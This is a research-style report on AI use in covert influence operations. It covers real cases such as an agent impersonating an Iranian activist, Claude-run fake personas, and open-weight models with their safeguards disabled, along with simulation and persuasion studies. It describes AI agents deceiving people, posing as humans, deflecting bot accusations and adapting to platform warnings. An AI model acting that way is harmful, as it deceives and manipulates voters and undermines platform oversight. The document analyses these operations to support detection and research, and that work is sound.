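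AI seems to have contributed little to this reach. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They also generated some fake material with AI, but OpenAI found this was a minority of the workload. The Peruvian hoax required a plausible letter, a convincing address and some knowledge of Polish history, all of which a competent propagandist could have supplied in 2016. OpenAI says both October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

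### When chatbots repeat a fake

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared on X that falsely accused Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated, and the analysis company Graphika and other researchers connected it to Storm-1516, the Russian operation whose invented stories Warren and Linvill had tracked. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S. Midterms*, before X suspended the account that posted it.

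The next morning, NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, asked several chatbots about the accusation. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated it. So did the AI summary at the top of Google's search results, which cited pages that did not mention the accusation. A model that searches the web for a very recent claim may find only sources spreading it, because nobody has published a rebuttal yet. Search engines have long had the same problem. It is unclear whether Storm-1516 was trying to influence chatbots, so the group may have benefited by accident.

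Chatbots did better in a test by NPR and NewsGuard that used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. The test presumably included many claims that journalists had already had time to check. If so, the two findings are compatible, and the risk is greatest in the first day or so after a fake appears, which may be long enough to matter if people are already voting.

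The 850,000 viewers are the largest audience reported for any single item discussed here, and they came from social media, not a planted article. Earlier Storm-1516 stories spread through paid or sympathetic influencers, and this one may have too. Fake views are cheap, so the number may be inflated, although there is no evidence that anyone bought these. No one knows how many more people heard the claim from a chatbot, and neither figure measures whether anyone changed their vote.

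### What AI added to reach

None of this measures uplift, because there is no matched set of operations without AI. The closest substitute may be to compare a channel before and after its staff began using AI. Telegram shows each post's views, so researchers could do this for Sputnik Moldova if they knew when its editor started using Claude.

Earlier Russian campaigns allow a rougher comparison. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Russian operators used a false persona to place articles in independent American news sites in 2016. In 2020 they recruited real freelance journalists who did not know whom they were working for, and in 2024 they secretly paid American influencers. The first two campaigns used much the same routes as "Bogus Bylines" and "Dark Clark" before operators had chatbots, so AI was not necessary for this kind of reach.

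AI may still have made this reach available to more operators. Darren Linvill told NPR that AI helped the Iranians write English that legitimate outlets were willing to publish, and that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years ago. This is the best evidence in the 18 cases that AI increased reach. The benefit was fluency, since one writer could have managed 100 articles between July 2025 and October 2026, or six or seven a month. An operator with enough money could have hired a native speaker, as the Russians did in 2020, at the risk that the writer would become suspicious and talk. For that operator, AI makes the work cheaper and safer without necessarily adding readers. Without AI, an operator who could not find such a writer might have had no articles published.

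The reach of OpenAI's disclosed operations seems to have risen. Johnson notes that few had previously been rated above Two, while four of the nine from 2026 were rated Four or Five. If platforms had caught the same share of operations throughout, this would count somewhat against the view that AI leaves reach unchanged. But OpenAI may have become better at tracing planted articles, or may have chosen larger cases to publish. The operators' experience could also explain some of the rise. Antoniuk reports evidence connecting "Dark Clark" to Politology, which Anthropic also linked to the Central African operation. If both links are right, two of the five breakouts came from a group that was doing this work long before it had language models.

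The five also offer little evidence that agents extend reach. People directed all of them and used AI mainly for writing, editing or administration. The more automated operations, such as LKM's article pipeline, the Bangladeshi video system and the MEK-aligned group's shared agent, were rated Two or Three. The comparison is weak, because Anthropic stopped LKM early and a lone operator in Bangladesh has fewer contacts than Russian intelligence. Still, it suggests that an agent that writes and posts well lacks the radio station, editor's trust or account with 600,000 followers that the successful operators had. To get any of these by itself, an agent would have to win people over gradually and change its approach when they did not respond.

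## Adaptivity: campaigns that agents have run

An agent can adapt by reacting, which means choosing what to do about a particular post or message, or by learning, which means doing more of what has worked and less of what has not. Posting without supervision is not in itself adaptive. Schroeder and colleagues' argument about swarms depends heavily on learning, because an agent that only reacts may make the same mistake in every conversation. In several operations disclosed since 2025, models did more than write. They often reacted to real people, but there is hardly any public evidence that they learned.

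### A hundred personas on X and Facebook

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake accounts for clients outside the United States. Each account had a persona with its own political leanings. When other users posted, Claude decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore the post, according to the client's goals. Claude also wrote the comments in a suitable language, wrote prompts for image generators and assessed the resulting images.

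Abidi reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI exploited to for hundreds of fake political personas* that the service ran at least four campaigns, which supported or undermined European, Iranian, Kenyan and Emirati interests. The campaigns' politics resembled those of state campaigns, but Anthropic could not confirm that a state was involved. People chose the clients, personas and aims, while the model chose many of the individual actions. The service is therefore near the border between AI-assisted and agent-run operations, and Anthropic calls this kind of use semi-autonomous.

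Claude was clearly reacting, since its choice depended on what someone else had just posted. It is much less clear whether the system learned. It kept a history of each persona's engagement, which could have shown the operator or the model what was working. But Anthropic lists keeping personas consistent among Claude's tasks, and a history is useful for that even if nobody studies the results. The operator had also decided at least one response to feedback in advance. Abidi reports that the accounts had instructions to reply with humour or sarcasm when someone accused them of being bots.

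Anthropic found that the operation had engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts and that nothing it posted went viral. The first figure does not show how many people noticed the personas, because a persona that comments under a stranger's post has engaged with the stranger even if the stranger never reads the comment. If the total was 30,000, each of 100 personas averaged 300 accounts, or about one new account a day for ten months. The lack of viral posts does not prove that the operation failed, because the operator was aiming for long-term engagement and mostly promoted moderate views.

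The model's advantage over a script was in choosing posts and writing relevant comments. A hundred scripted accounts could have liked and shared just as many posts by searching for keywords. But they would have made some bad choices, such as liking a post mocking a client's favourite politician because it contained his name, and their comments would have been stock phrases. The model's choices and comments may have won more replies than a script would have, but nobody has published the comparison.

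### An agent posing as an activist

The agent in the MEK-aligned operation of 2026 had longer and more personal contact with its audience. The MEK, or People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, is an exiled opposition movement whose political front is called the National Council of Resistance of Iran. Anthropic found that at least four of the people running the operation worked for the council's media outlets. They shared an AI agent built on Claude. Each of the agent's workspaces kept long-term memory files that included approved sources and banned words. These files let the agent keep producing material without a person directing each session.

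The operators' most unusual use of it was to impersonate a real activist. They had it read about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts to copy his style, told it in Persian that it was now him, and used it to discuss politics with his contacts inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

An agent in a conversation has to react, because each reply depends on the last message. This operation also had a way to learn from its conversations. It analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages from them and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people, which could have shaped what it told them next. However, humans updated the memory files and a committee reviewed the operation's content, so if the operation did improve over time, the operators may have done most of the learning. The agent presumably had more freedom in private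 than in public, because a committee could hardly review each reply during a live chat.

The private chats reached a small number of real people. The impersonation accounts sent one invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. Anthropic could not confirm how much real engagement the public accounts drew. The operation also sorted Iranians by city, occupation, politics and arrest history, so the danger to people in Iran may have had little to do with persuasion.

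A script could have sent the headline to the same 30 people, but it could not have kept up a conversation with any of them, and one odd answer might have exposed the impersonation. Compared with a Persian-speaking member of the movement, the agent mainly added scale. At 20 seconds a post, that person could have read all 8,400 posts in about 47 hours and then imitated the activist passably, but only in a few conversations at a time, while the agent could handle dozens. Whether the impersonator was a person or an agent, the contacts' trust would have come from the activist whose identity the operators had used.

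### The campaigns in the New York Times

Anthropic could cut both of these operations off from Claude by banning their accounts. In a New York Times investigation of 18 September 2026, Frenkel and colleagues described operators who avoided that risk by using Chinese open-weight models, which they could modify and run on their own computers. In most of the cases, the operators had also switched off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from creating fake accounts or manipulating discussions.

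In *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of the investigation, Brookings researcher Kyle Chan says open models allow a new level of autonomy because no company can shut the system down. Platforms can still remove the accounts, but the agents can carry on with new ones.

US officials told the newspaper that agents had handled every stage of these campaigns, from opening accounts to coordinating their messages. Investigators traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to states and two Israeli campaigns to private companies. This is the largest role reported for agents in any disclosed operation, but the claim is also the hardest to check. The officials spoke anonymously because they were not authorised to discuss the subject. They may well have seen intelligence that outsiders cannot, but "every stage" could describe an agent that chooses its own targets and tactics or one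 that works through a list a person wrote.

The same sources called the campaigns crude. They described accounts being opened and filled with posts, which an agent can do unattended without checking whether anyone has responded. Faster posting with fewer staff would be a scale effect. To demonstrate adaptivity, the officials would have to show that the agents changed something after a message failed or a platform removed an account, and the public evidence includes no such example.

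### The Iranian accounts and their followers

Only the Iranian campaign has a reported audience. Nearly 80,000 people followed its accounts in the first half of 2026. The accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, shared popular memes and anti-Republican views, and tagged journalists and politicians.

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) almost certainly describes the same network, or at least the part of it on Meta's platforms. Meta removed four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts run from Iran, whose invented owners included activists, students and graphic designers in Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026) dates Meta's disclosure to 27 August, three weeks before the New York Times investigation.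 The newspaper's audience figure may therefore come from Meta's, in which case the two are not independent evidence.

Meta does not mention agents in this case. It refers to "operators" throughout, and the only use of AI it describes is generating some of the content. This doesn't contradict the officials, because a platform sees what an account does but may not know what software is running it. But only anonymous sources support the claim that agents won these followers.

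Other networks in Meta's report show what operations achieved with different uses of AI.

| Network | Accounts, Pages and groups removed | Largest following | Ad spending reported | Use of AI that Meta described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian, posing as Americans | 35 | 79,400 on Instagram | None | Some AI-generated content |
| Iranian, aimed mainly at Azerbaijan | 118 | 77,200 on Instagram | None | AI images and video characters |
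| Israeli, for hire | 1,263 | 248,000 on Instagram | About $100 | Automated comments |
| Run from France and Spain, promoting Russian interests | 38 | 184,200 on Facebook Pages | About $21,400 | None specified |
| Russian, behind the International Burke Institute | 24 | About 200 on each platform | About $6,400 | Invented experts with AI photos and videos |

The Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan, which neither Meta nor the New York Times attributes to agents, had almost as many Instagram followers as the one that posed as Americans. But it had three times as many Instagram accounts, so it averaged about 800 followers per account, compared with about 2,560 for the network that posed as Americans. Agents might explain the gap, but so might popular memes or the size of the US population, which is more than 30 times that of Azerbaijan.

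Some of the followers may be fake. The network had only 31 Instagram accounts and Meta counts each follower once, so the network cannot have supplied many of them itself. But an operator can buy followers, likes and views, or an old account that already has followers. Even real people who follow a meme account may read the jokes and ignore the politics. Researchers would learn more from the number of real people who replied to the posts or shared them, but neither Meta nor the reprinted investigation gives that number.

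A scripted network of 35 accounts could have done much of what Meta describes, such as reposting popular memes and tagging politicians from a list. Meta adds that the accounts tagged journalists and politicians to ask them to collaborate on content. If one of them had written back, continuing the conversation would have taken a person or an agent rather than a script. At Musser's writing speeds, four to 18 people could have run the whole network with each account posting 20 times a day, and a state can easily afford that many. Agents may have saved Iran those wages, but they were not necessary for an operation of this size.

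### IntelEye's thousand accounts

One of the Israeli companies was IntelEye, which former employees of the spyware firm NSO Group founded in Tel Aviv in 2023. In *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps*, a US security official says the company's agents opened thousands of accounts across four social networks. They joined arguments about Israel's forthcoming national election, and some posts backed Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu while others attacked him.

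IntelEye acknowledges that it ran agents on real accounts but denies that it was trying to influence anyone. Its co-founder Maor Sellek told the New York Times that the company "does not operate influence campaigns", according to the Jerusalem Post. Sellek described the work as defensive research into how someone might misuse a model with weak safeguards, in this case the Chinese model DeepSeek, and said it was meant to improve detection. The company bought 10,000 accounts and gave them to agents, but only about 1,000 worked. The agents left comments to boost engagement but had little success.

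The posts on both sides of the argument fit this explanation, because a political client would normally want one side to win. They would also fit a campaign to inflame the dispute or a demonstration for future customers. Describing the work as defensive doesn't establish its purpose, because the Turkish company that built a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections also presented its product as a defence against disinformation. IntelEye's purpose makes no difference to the voters who read the comments, and IntelEye could have tested the agents on a simulated network instead.

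Sellek and the official also disagree about what the agents did. If IntelEye bought its accounts, the agents did not open them, and this campaign was less autonomous than the general description suggests. Sellek has a reason to understate the campaign's success, since a company accused of meddling in an election would want its influence to look small. But the newspaper's sources, who have no such reason, also found the campaigns crude.

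If each account costs ten cents, about the price of phone verification on X or Instagram, 10,000 accounts cost $1,000. Because nine in ten fail, each working account costs $1. If a working account leaves 20 comments before the platform removes it, the account alone adds five cents to the cost of each comment, about what NATO StratCom COE paid for a fake comment in 2022 and 2023. An operator who only wanted to make a post look busy would have gained almost nothing by using agents, unless the agents' comments were more convincing.

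It is not clear why so many accounts failed. They may have been dead when IntelEye bought them, or the platforms may have caught them. Two Six Technologies suggests that platform defences may also explain why Russian and Chinese operators are not widely using agents to create accounts on X, or that the operators may lack the skills. In its data, operators reuse old accounts for new campaigns instead.

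A thousand working accounts would have been enough for the agents to learn something from testing messages. If each account left five comments a day and each comment had 20 real viewers, the comments would have had 100,000 viewings a day. The earlier example of testing two versions of a message needed about 86,000 viewings, so IntelEye's agents could have run roughly one such test a day, while the 100 personas of 2025 would have needed more than a week for each. This is far fewer than the millions of tests that Schroeder and colleagues imagine, but a month of daily tests might still improve a campaign noticeably. Nothing in Sellek's description of the results suggests that this happened.

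The agents had so little success that they cannot have done much better than a script would have. A thousand scripted accounts could have posted as many comments, though many would have been irrelevant to the posts they replied to. The agents' comments were probably more relevant. If they still failed to draw people in, either the comments lacked something other than relevance, or too few people saw them for relevance to matter.

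### What Meta called significant

The New York Times cited Meta's August report as further evidence of the trend and quoted its phrase "technically significant development". Meta had put "perhaps" before the phrase, which described operators experimenting with AI and other software to automate the creation and distribution of content at scale. This kind of automation does not require an agent, since a fixed program that sends each new post to a language model and publishes the reply would also qualify.

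Elsewhere in the report, Meta says it expects agents that can plan, carry out tasks in several steps and adapt to feedback to be a "qualitative shift", but it had not yet seen malicious actors use them "extensively at scale". That doesn't rule out a few crude campaigns, and it is consistent with Meta's view that human, technical and organisational bottlenecks still prevent operators from automating everything.

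The newspaper also quoted Meta as saying that AI was now part of systems that work with minimal human intervention. Meta's own wording is more cautious. It says that developments "suggest a transition" to such systems, and that the intervention is minimal "per unit of output". If five people spend a week setting up a program that publishes 50,000 comments, they have put about 14 seconds of work into each comment, but they may still have made every decision about the campaign.

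Meta says it disrupted several networks that were experimenting in this way. Its main example is the Israeli for-hire network in the table. The network's targets were in eight countries, including France, Iran and Togo, and do not match IntelEye's. A few main accounts posed as news outlets, religious organisations and activists. Clusters of automated accounts used an AI service to write comments on the main accounts' posts, so that the posts would look popular and reach more people. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child".

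The comments fitted the posts, so the system reacted, but mostly to material from its own side. This is easier than answering a stranger, and an operator learns little from it about what persuades real people. The network's Instagram accounts had about 248,000 followers. Less than 0.5% of them can have been the network's own accounts, but others may have been bought, as with the Iranian network. Meta doesn't estimate how many followers the automated comments attracted.

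A script with a few hundred stock phrases could have produced as many comments. Readers and moderators might have noticed its repetition sooner, so the language model probably made the false popularity more believable. The model did not need to be an agent, because writing a comment under a given post is a single step.

Meta expects the next phase of the contest to be determined "less by content quality than by operational scale and adaptation speed". It could test whether agents adapt, because it has a record of what each removed account posted, when, and how real users responded. It could check whether agent-run accounts changed their topics or tone after several unanswered posts in a row, and whether they did so faster than accounts run by scripts or people.

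## Adaptivity: what simulated social networks show

In a simulated social network, researchers run the platform and every user on it, so they can trace why an account changed its behaviour and whether anyone who read its posts changed their mind. Outsiders can rarely learn either about a real account. Researchers can also repeat a simulated campaign with one thing changed, which is impossible with a real election.

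### How a simulated campaign works

The simulated users are language models. Software gives each model a profile, with details such as age, occupation and political views, and places it in a network of accounts that follow one another. In each round, the software shows the model some recent posts, and the model decides whether a person with that profile would post, reply, share something or stay silent.

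A minority of the accounts are operators, whose prompt tells them to promote a cause, and the rest are the audience. Some researchers measure the audience's behavior, such as how often it shares the operators' posts. Others measure its beliefs, usually by having the model answer questions in character before and after the campaign. Only the belief measurements bear on the last term of the uplift formula, the change in belief per viewing.

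### Coordination without a script

The main simulation in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* had 50 agents, all running on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model. Ten were operators and 40 were ordinary users, according to USC Information Sciences Institute. The operators had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The ordinary users had profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election, and half of them sympathised with the campaign.

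The researchers ran the simulation ten times, for 50 rounds each, under three conditions. In the first, the operators knew the goal but not who else was pursuing it. In the second, their prompts also named their teammates. In the third, they also held a private discussion every five rounds. Each operator read a summary of how recent posts had performed and made three proposals. A separate model then sent the five most popular proposals to the whole team.

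| Measure | Shared goal only | Teammates named | Group deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Density of ties among operators (1 = every possible tie) | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Overlap in what pairs of operators re-shared (1 = identical) | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Original posts on the platform with the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
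| Comments by ordinary users per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The operators mostly re-shared one another even without knowing who their teammates were, although each had only nine teammates among the 49 other accounts. Nobody had scripted this, but it isn't very surprising, since accounts promoting the same candidate will tend to share posts that support that candidate.

The researchers conclude that simply knowing one's teammates produces nearly as much coordination as deliberating with them. However, in their second condition, the prompt that named the teammates also told operators that they "must actively coordinate" and that coordination was "not optional", so the increase from 83% to 96% may mostly reflect obedience to those instructions. The agents did work out for themselves how to coordinate, but showing that names alone are enough would require a prompt that listed the names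 without ordering the agents to coordinate.

The third condition is the nearest to learning, because the operators saw what had worked. Ordinary users re-shared their posts 17% more than in the second condition, where operators only knew who their teammates were, but did not comment more. The audience was no more varied, and ordinary users took about as long to adopt the hashtag as in the other conditions. This is a modest gain given that the operators held a planning meeting every five rounds. The comparison may understate the value of learning, because operators in the second condition were already copying posts that had done well. A single larger run of each condition, with 100 operators among 500 agents, gave a similar pattern.

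A script could have scored higher than the agents on most of the coordination measures. If it were given a list of teammates and told to re-share only their posts, 100% of its re-shares would go to teammates. Agents improve on a script only if they win over more ordinary users or look less suspicious, but the simulation had no scripted accounts for comparison and no moderators to avoid.

### Spreading, amplifying and countering a narrative

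In *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks*, Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of using operator accounts on a network of 1,000 agents. Fixed rules decided when each account acted, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the text. The researchers varied the operators' share of accounts from zero to 45% and ran each setting five times.

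In the first approach, operators spread a prepared message about immigration through posts and replies, without analysing what others were saying. In the second, they watched a discussion about China, Europe and the United States, identified the dominant view, and amplified it with likes, shares and supportive replies. In the third, they identified the dominant view in a discussion of the war in Ukraine and posted an opposing message in reply to posts that expressed it.

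A user counts as reached here if they read at least one of the operators' messages. Spreading a new message reached more than 80% of ordinary users only when operators made up 30% of the network. Amplification typically reached that many whatever the operators' share of the network. Countering reached over 90% in four runs out of five when operators made up 4% of the network, or about 40 accounts.

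Opinions followed a different pattern. Agreement with the immigration message declined without operators. A few operators slowed the decline, and many reversed it. Amplification added little because agreement with the dominant view was already growing without it. Countering had the largest effect. Agreement with the dominant view rose when nobody opposed it and fell at every density of operators.

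The accounts in the first approach resemble an AI-assisted bot network, since a model writes their posts but they don't look for openings, while the other two sets of accounts react to events. Each approach had its own topic, so the difference in results could come from how the model handles immigration and Ukraine. Countering may also have been easier, because the first accounts to contradict a view that everyone else is repeating have a lot of room to change minds. Without these confounds, the comparison would support the argument that accounts gain reach by joining conversations, which a sceptic about distribution would have to answer.

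The operators reacted but did not learn. People chose the campaign's goals and approach in advance, and Buitrago López and colleagues accept that the campaign is better described as "hybrid" than as fully autonomous. A script that replied to every post containing the word "Ukraine" might have reached nearly as many users, though its replies would have been less relevant.

### Opinion change compared with no campaign

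Olejnik and colleagues simulated a larger population, with 10,000 civilians. For each of two campaigns, they completed 13 matched pairs of runs, each pair having one run with 1,000 operators and one without. Google's Gemma 4 31B model played all the civilians and operators.

One campaign promoted trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and moved them by 0.130 and 0.132 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The other reduced trust in public institutions by 0.336 points. All three effects were statistically significant. About half the civilians had at least one recorded interaction with an operator.

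The size of these effects depends on a formula that the researchers chose. When a civilian sees a post, a language model judges its direction and persuasiveness, and the software calculates the change in the civilian's score:

change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × the civilian's own weight × discount for repetition × update rate × direction × the judge's confidence

Doubling the update rate would double the change from each post, except where a score hit the end of the scale. The 0.336 therefore does not show how far real people would move, as Olejnik and colleagues acknowledge. The simulation is more useful for finding where an effect comes from. In the campaign against public institutions, 90% of the exposures the software processed changed a score, compared with about 30% for the other two topics, which helps explain its larger effect.

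The study also gives some indication of what adaptation contributed. Opinions on Russia and insects moved mostly while operators were first publishing material, and opinions on institutions moved mostly while they were amplifying it. Both phases come before the one in which the manager agent can revise the plan. But the campaign could then return to an earlier phase, so some of the movement may have followed a revision. Olejnik and colleagues did not report a matched run with operators but no manager, which would have shown how much adaptation contributed.

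*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated opinion change through the text the models wrote, without a formula. The researchers gave 200 simulated people the stances of real Reddit users and added 80 agents that argued against the majority for 50 rounds. Compared with a run without the agents, the final share opposed to capitalism was 33 percentage points higher, but the share opposed to feminism was only half a point higher. The researchers attribute the difference to a weaker consensus on capitalism. That explanation fits poorly with their own baseline, in which 89% ended up in favour of capitalism and 80% in favour of feminism.

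In their other tests, the effect depended heavily on volume. Five or 20 agents had no detectable effect on the 200 simulated people, and 80 agents that posted only every eighth round had almost none. But in a population of 50, a single agent whose posts everyone saw raised the share on its side from 10% to 43%. Since a single agent can't coordinate with others, exposure alone can have a large effect on simulated people.

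### One source or four, with exposure matched

That result illustrates a problem with most claims about coordinated accounts. Suppose readers see one hostile post a day from a single account, or four a day, one from each of four accounts. If opinions move further in the second case, readers may have been swayed by seeing several people agree, or just by reading four times as much propaganda. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to hold constant the number of hostile posts each reader sees. This fixes the first three terms of the uplift formula, so any remaining difference must come from the change in belief per viewing.

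In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) ran this experiment with 12 ordinary agents per trial. The agents discussed a question about platform policy, such as whether to label AI-made content, over six rounds, with positions ranging from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support). After the first round, every agent's feed contained four posts from other ordinary agents and one from the campaign. The campaign's posts came either from a single account or from four accounts that made the same argument in their own words and took turns in each reader's feed. Either way, the campaign had exactly 60 viewings, from 12 readers over five rounds.

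The researchers fixed their analysis plan before looking at the results. They ran 448 trials with seven open-weight models, four topics and four random starting points, including 112 direct comparisons between one source and four. With the four main models, four sources moved opinion 0.057 points further than one (95% interval −0.009 to 0.125). With three larger models, four sources moved opinion 0.040 points less (−0.113 to 0.035). Neither difference is reliably distinguishable from zero. The plan also required the advantage to appear in most topics, but it appeared in two of four with the main models and one of four with the larger ones.

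This null result is fairly precise, since the intervals make an advantage of more than about 0.13 points (2% of the scale) unlikely. Whether that is negligible depends on how far one source moves readers on its own. If one source moves them by 0.2 points, four sources could be 60% more effective without the experiment detecting it.

The result is evidence against the idea that spreading a message over more accounts makes each viewing more persuasive. It is weaker evidence against the argument from manufactured consensus, because no reader saw two campaign accounts agreeing in the same feed. A stronger test of that argument would give the campaign three of the five posts in each feed and vary whether one account or three had written them. The four accounts also worked from a fixed argument and did not respond to readers, so the experiment tested the number of accounts and variety of wording,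 not adaptivity. Usman and Williamson add that coordination may help real campaigns reach more people or choose better targets, two advantages that the experiment's matching deliberately removes.

They also found that ordinary agents that read one another's posts began to use slightly more similar words, even with no campaign. Without a campaign-free run for comparison, researchers could mistake this convergence for the campaign's influence.

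### Accounts that learn from results

*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict the null result. Its simulations had 900 ordinary users and up to 100 malicious ones, and mainly used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. With the number of initial posts held constant, likes, comments and re-shares from ordinary users rose with the number of malicious accounts, though each extra account added less. Many accounts that rarely acted also did better than one that acted constantly.

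The two findings are compatible. Ren and colleagues counted engagement, and a recommendation system determined who saw each post, so the larger groups may have had more viewers. Usman and Williamson gave both campaigns the same viewers and measured opinion. If both are right, extra accounts increase an operation's reach but do not make each viewing more persuasive.

Ren and colleagues also tested learning more directly than the other simulations did. After acting, each malicious agent reviewed how its posts had done, wrote notes on what to change, and shared the notes with the group. The group won significantly less engagement when the researchers removed this step, and removing only the shared notes also reduced engagement. Agents that coordinated by observing one another did better than agents that took orders from a leader. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, however,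 a central planning step helped a little, so it is unclear whether a swarm benefits from central direction.

The malicious agents adapted to countermeasures too. Halfway through some runs, the platform put a warning on everything they had posted. They responded by writing many more new posts in more careful language. Their misinformation still spread more slowly than before, so the adaptation did not make up for the warnings. (No real platform could label every false post correctly, as this one did.)

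### How simulated readers differ from people

All of these results about audiences come from language models standing in for people. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, tested how accurately models do this. They asked 391 people in Britain for their views on three topics, such as a universal basic income, showed them three Reddit comments on each, and asked for their views again. They then had six models predict each person's final view from that person's profile, initial view and the comments shown.

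Five of the six models showed no consistent bias in one direction, but their predictions for individuals were off by an average of 0.6 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, was biased and had the largest average error, at 0.9. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* used this model, although that study measured sharing and hashtags, not opinions. Simulated people changed their views more often than real people but by smaller amounts, and they drifted towards neutral answers. When the models had to guess a person's initial view from the profile, their predictions failed altogether, which casts doubt on simulations that run for dozens of rounds from invented starting points.

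Whether simulated people are easier to persuade than real ones depends on the model. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used data from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes it. Eight models played the original poster and responded to 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller relative of the model that Buitrago López and colleagues used, accepted about three quarters of the replies that had failed with the real person. GLM-4.7 rejected about 60% of those that had succeeded. Some of the error may come from the data, since posters may not have read every reply they left unacknowledged.

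Simulated agents also reflect the opinions of the underlying model. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 runs on small networks. With one persuader, the other agents usually moved towards its position. With two persuaders on opposite sides, they ended up close to the answer the model gives without a profile or feed. A simulated campaign may therefore do well because the model already favoured its position. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) also warns that messages a model writes for a campaign may not express the position the campaign intended.

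The size of an effect in a simulation is thus a poor guide to its size among people, and is probably too large. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of attempts to validate simulated participants, cites two sets of experiments in which models predicted quite well which effects would be larger but overestimated their size. Comparisons between tactics may not carry over any better than absolute effects, because comparing messages requires judging which ones people would find more convincing, and Pohl and colleagues found that models could not do this for comments.

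This applies to the null result too. A language model doesn't feel embarrassment or a need to belong, so it may ignore a crowd that would sway a person. Findings about who sees what are more reliable because they depend more on the platform's rules than on its users' psychology, although the researchers wrote those rules themselves.

### The missing scripted accounts

None of these simulations compares agents with a conventional bot network, though adding one would not be difficult. *TeleTwin* (2026), which simulates Telegram channels during a crisis, includes two versions without a language model to test whether the model reproduces real activity any better than simple rules. In one version, channels repeat their own old posts at their usual rate. In the other, they also post more when official sources do. Other simulations could similarly replace their operators with accounts that post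 from a fixed stock of messages and reply to keywords.

The study by Ren and colleagues comes closest to the comparison needed here because it removes the malicious agents' ability to learn and leaves the rest of the campaign in place. Its result suggests that learning helps. But the agents that could not learn were still language models that chose what to do and wrote their own posts, so they were much more capable than scripts. The study also measured engagement instead of opinion, and did not give both groups the same number of viewers or the same budget.

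A better experiment would compare scripted accounts, accounts that post AI-written text on a fixed schedule, and agents that learn, all at equal cost. A first run, with the accounts competing freely for attention, would show which type reaches the most users. A second run, with exposure matched as Usman and Williamson did, would show whether the agents also persuade more per viewing, but it would need human readers for the result to be reliable.

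## Quality: what controlled persuasion studies show

Simulated readers are a poor substitute for real ones, but researchers have also run persuasion experiments on tens of thousands of people. These experiments measure the last term of the uplift formula, the change in belief per viewing. The other three terms don't affect the results because everyone assigned a message receives it. Typically, researchers randomly assign some people to read a text or talk to a chatbot and others to do something unrelated to politics, then compare the two groups' opinions.

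Whether AI writes better propaganda than people do is a separate question from whether a conversation persuades better than a text. Better text would help any operation that uses a language model, but an advantage from conversation would matter more for agents, because they can hold thousands of conversations at once.

Persuasion studies report their results in two kinds of percentage point, which can't be compared directly. Some studies give the change in average agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. If everyone moves from 60 to 65, the effect is five points, even though nobody has changed sides. Other studies give the change in the share of people who agree, so a five-point effect means five more people in every hundred agree.

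### Machine-written text and real propaganda

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared AI text with six short articles that investigators had traced to covert campaigns, probably run by Iran or Russia. For each article's topic, they gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the article's main point, plus three propaganda articles on other topics as models of style, and had it write three versions. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 Americans. Each person read articles on two of the topics and, as a control, gave an opinion on the other four without reading anything.

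| What people read on the topic | Share who agreed with the main claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, written from a prompt in better English | 46.4% |
| The same, using only the best article on each topic | 52.7% |

GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19.1 points and the originals by 23, a quality ratio of about 0.83. With a little human help, GPT-3's articles matched the originals. The last row suggests that AI could do better than the propagandists, but this result is less reliable than the others because the researchers picked the best articles using the survey results, which a propagandist would not have before publishing.

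The effects are very large, probably because few Americans had firm opinions on these topics. One article reported that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the border wall, and the survey then asked readers whether Saudi Arabia had made that promise.

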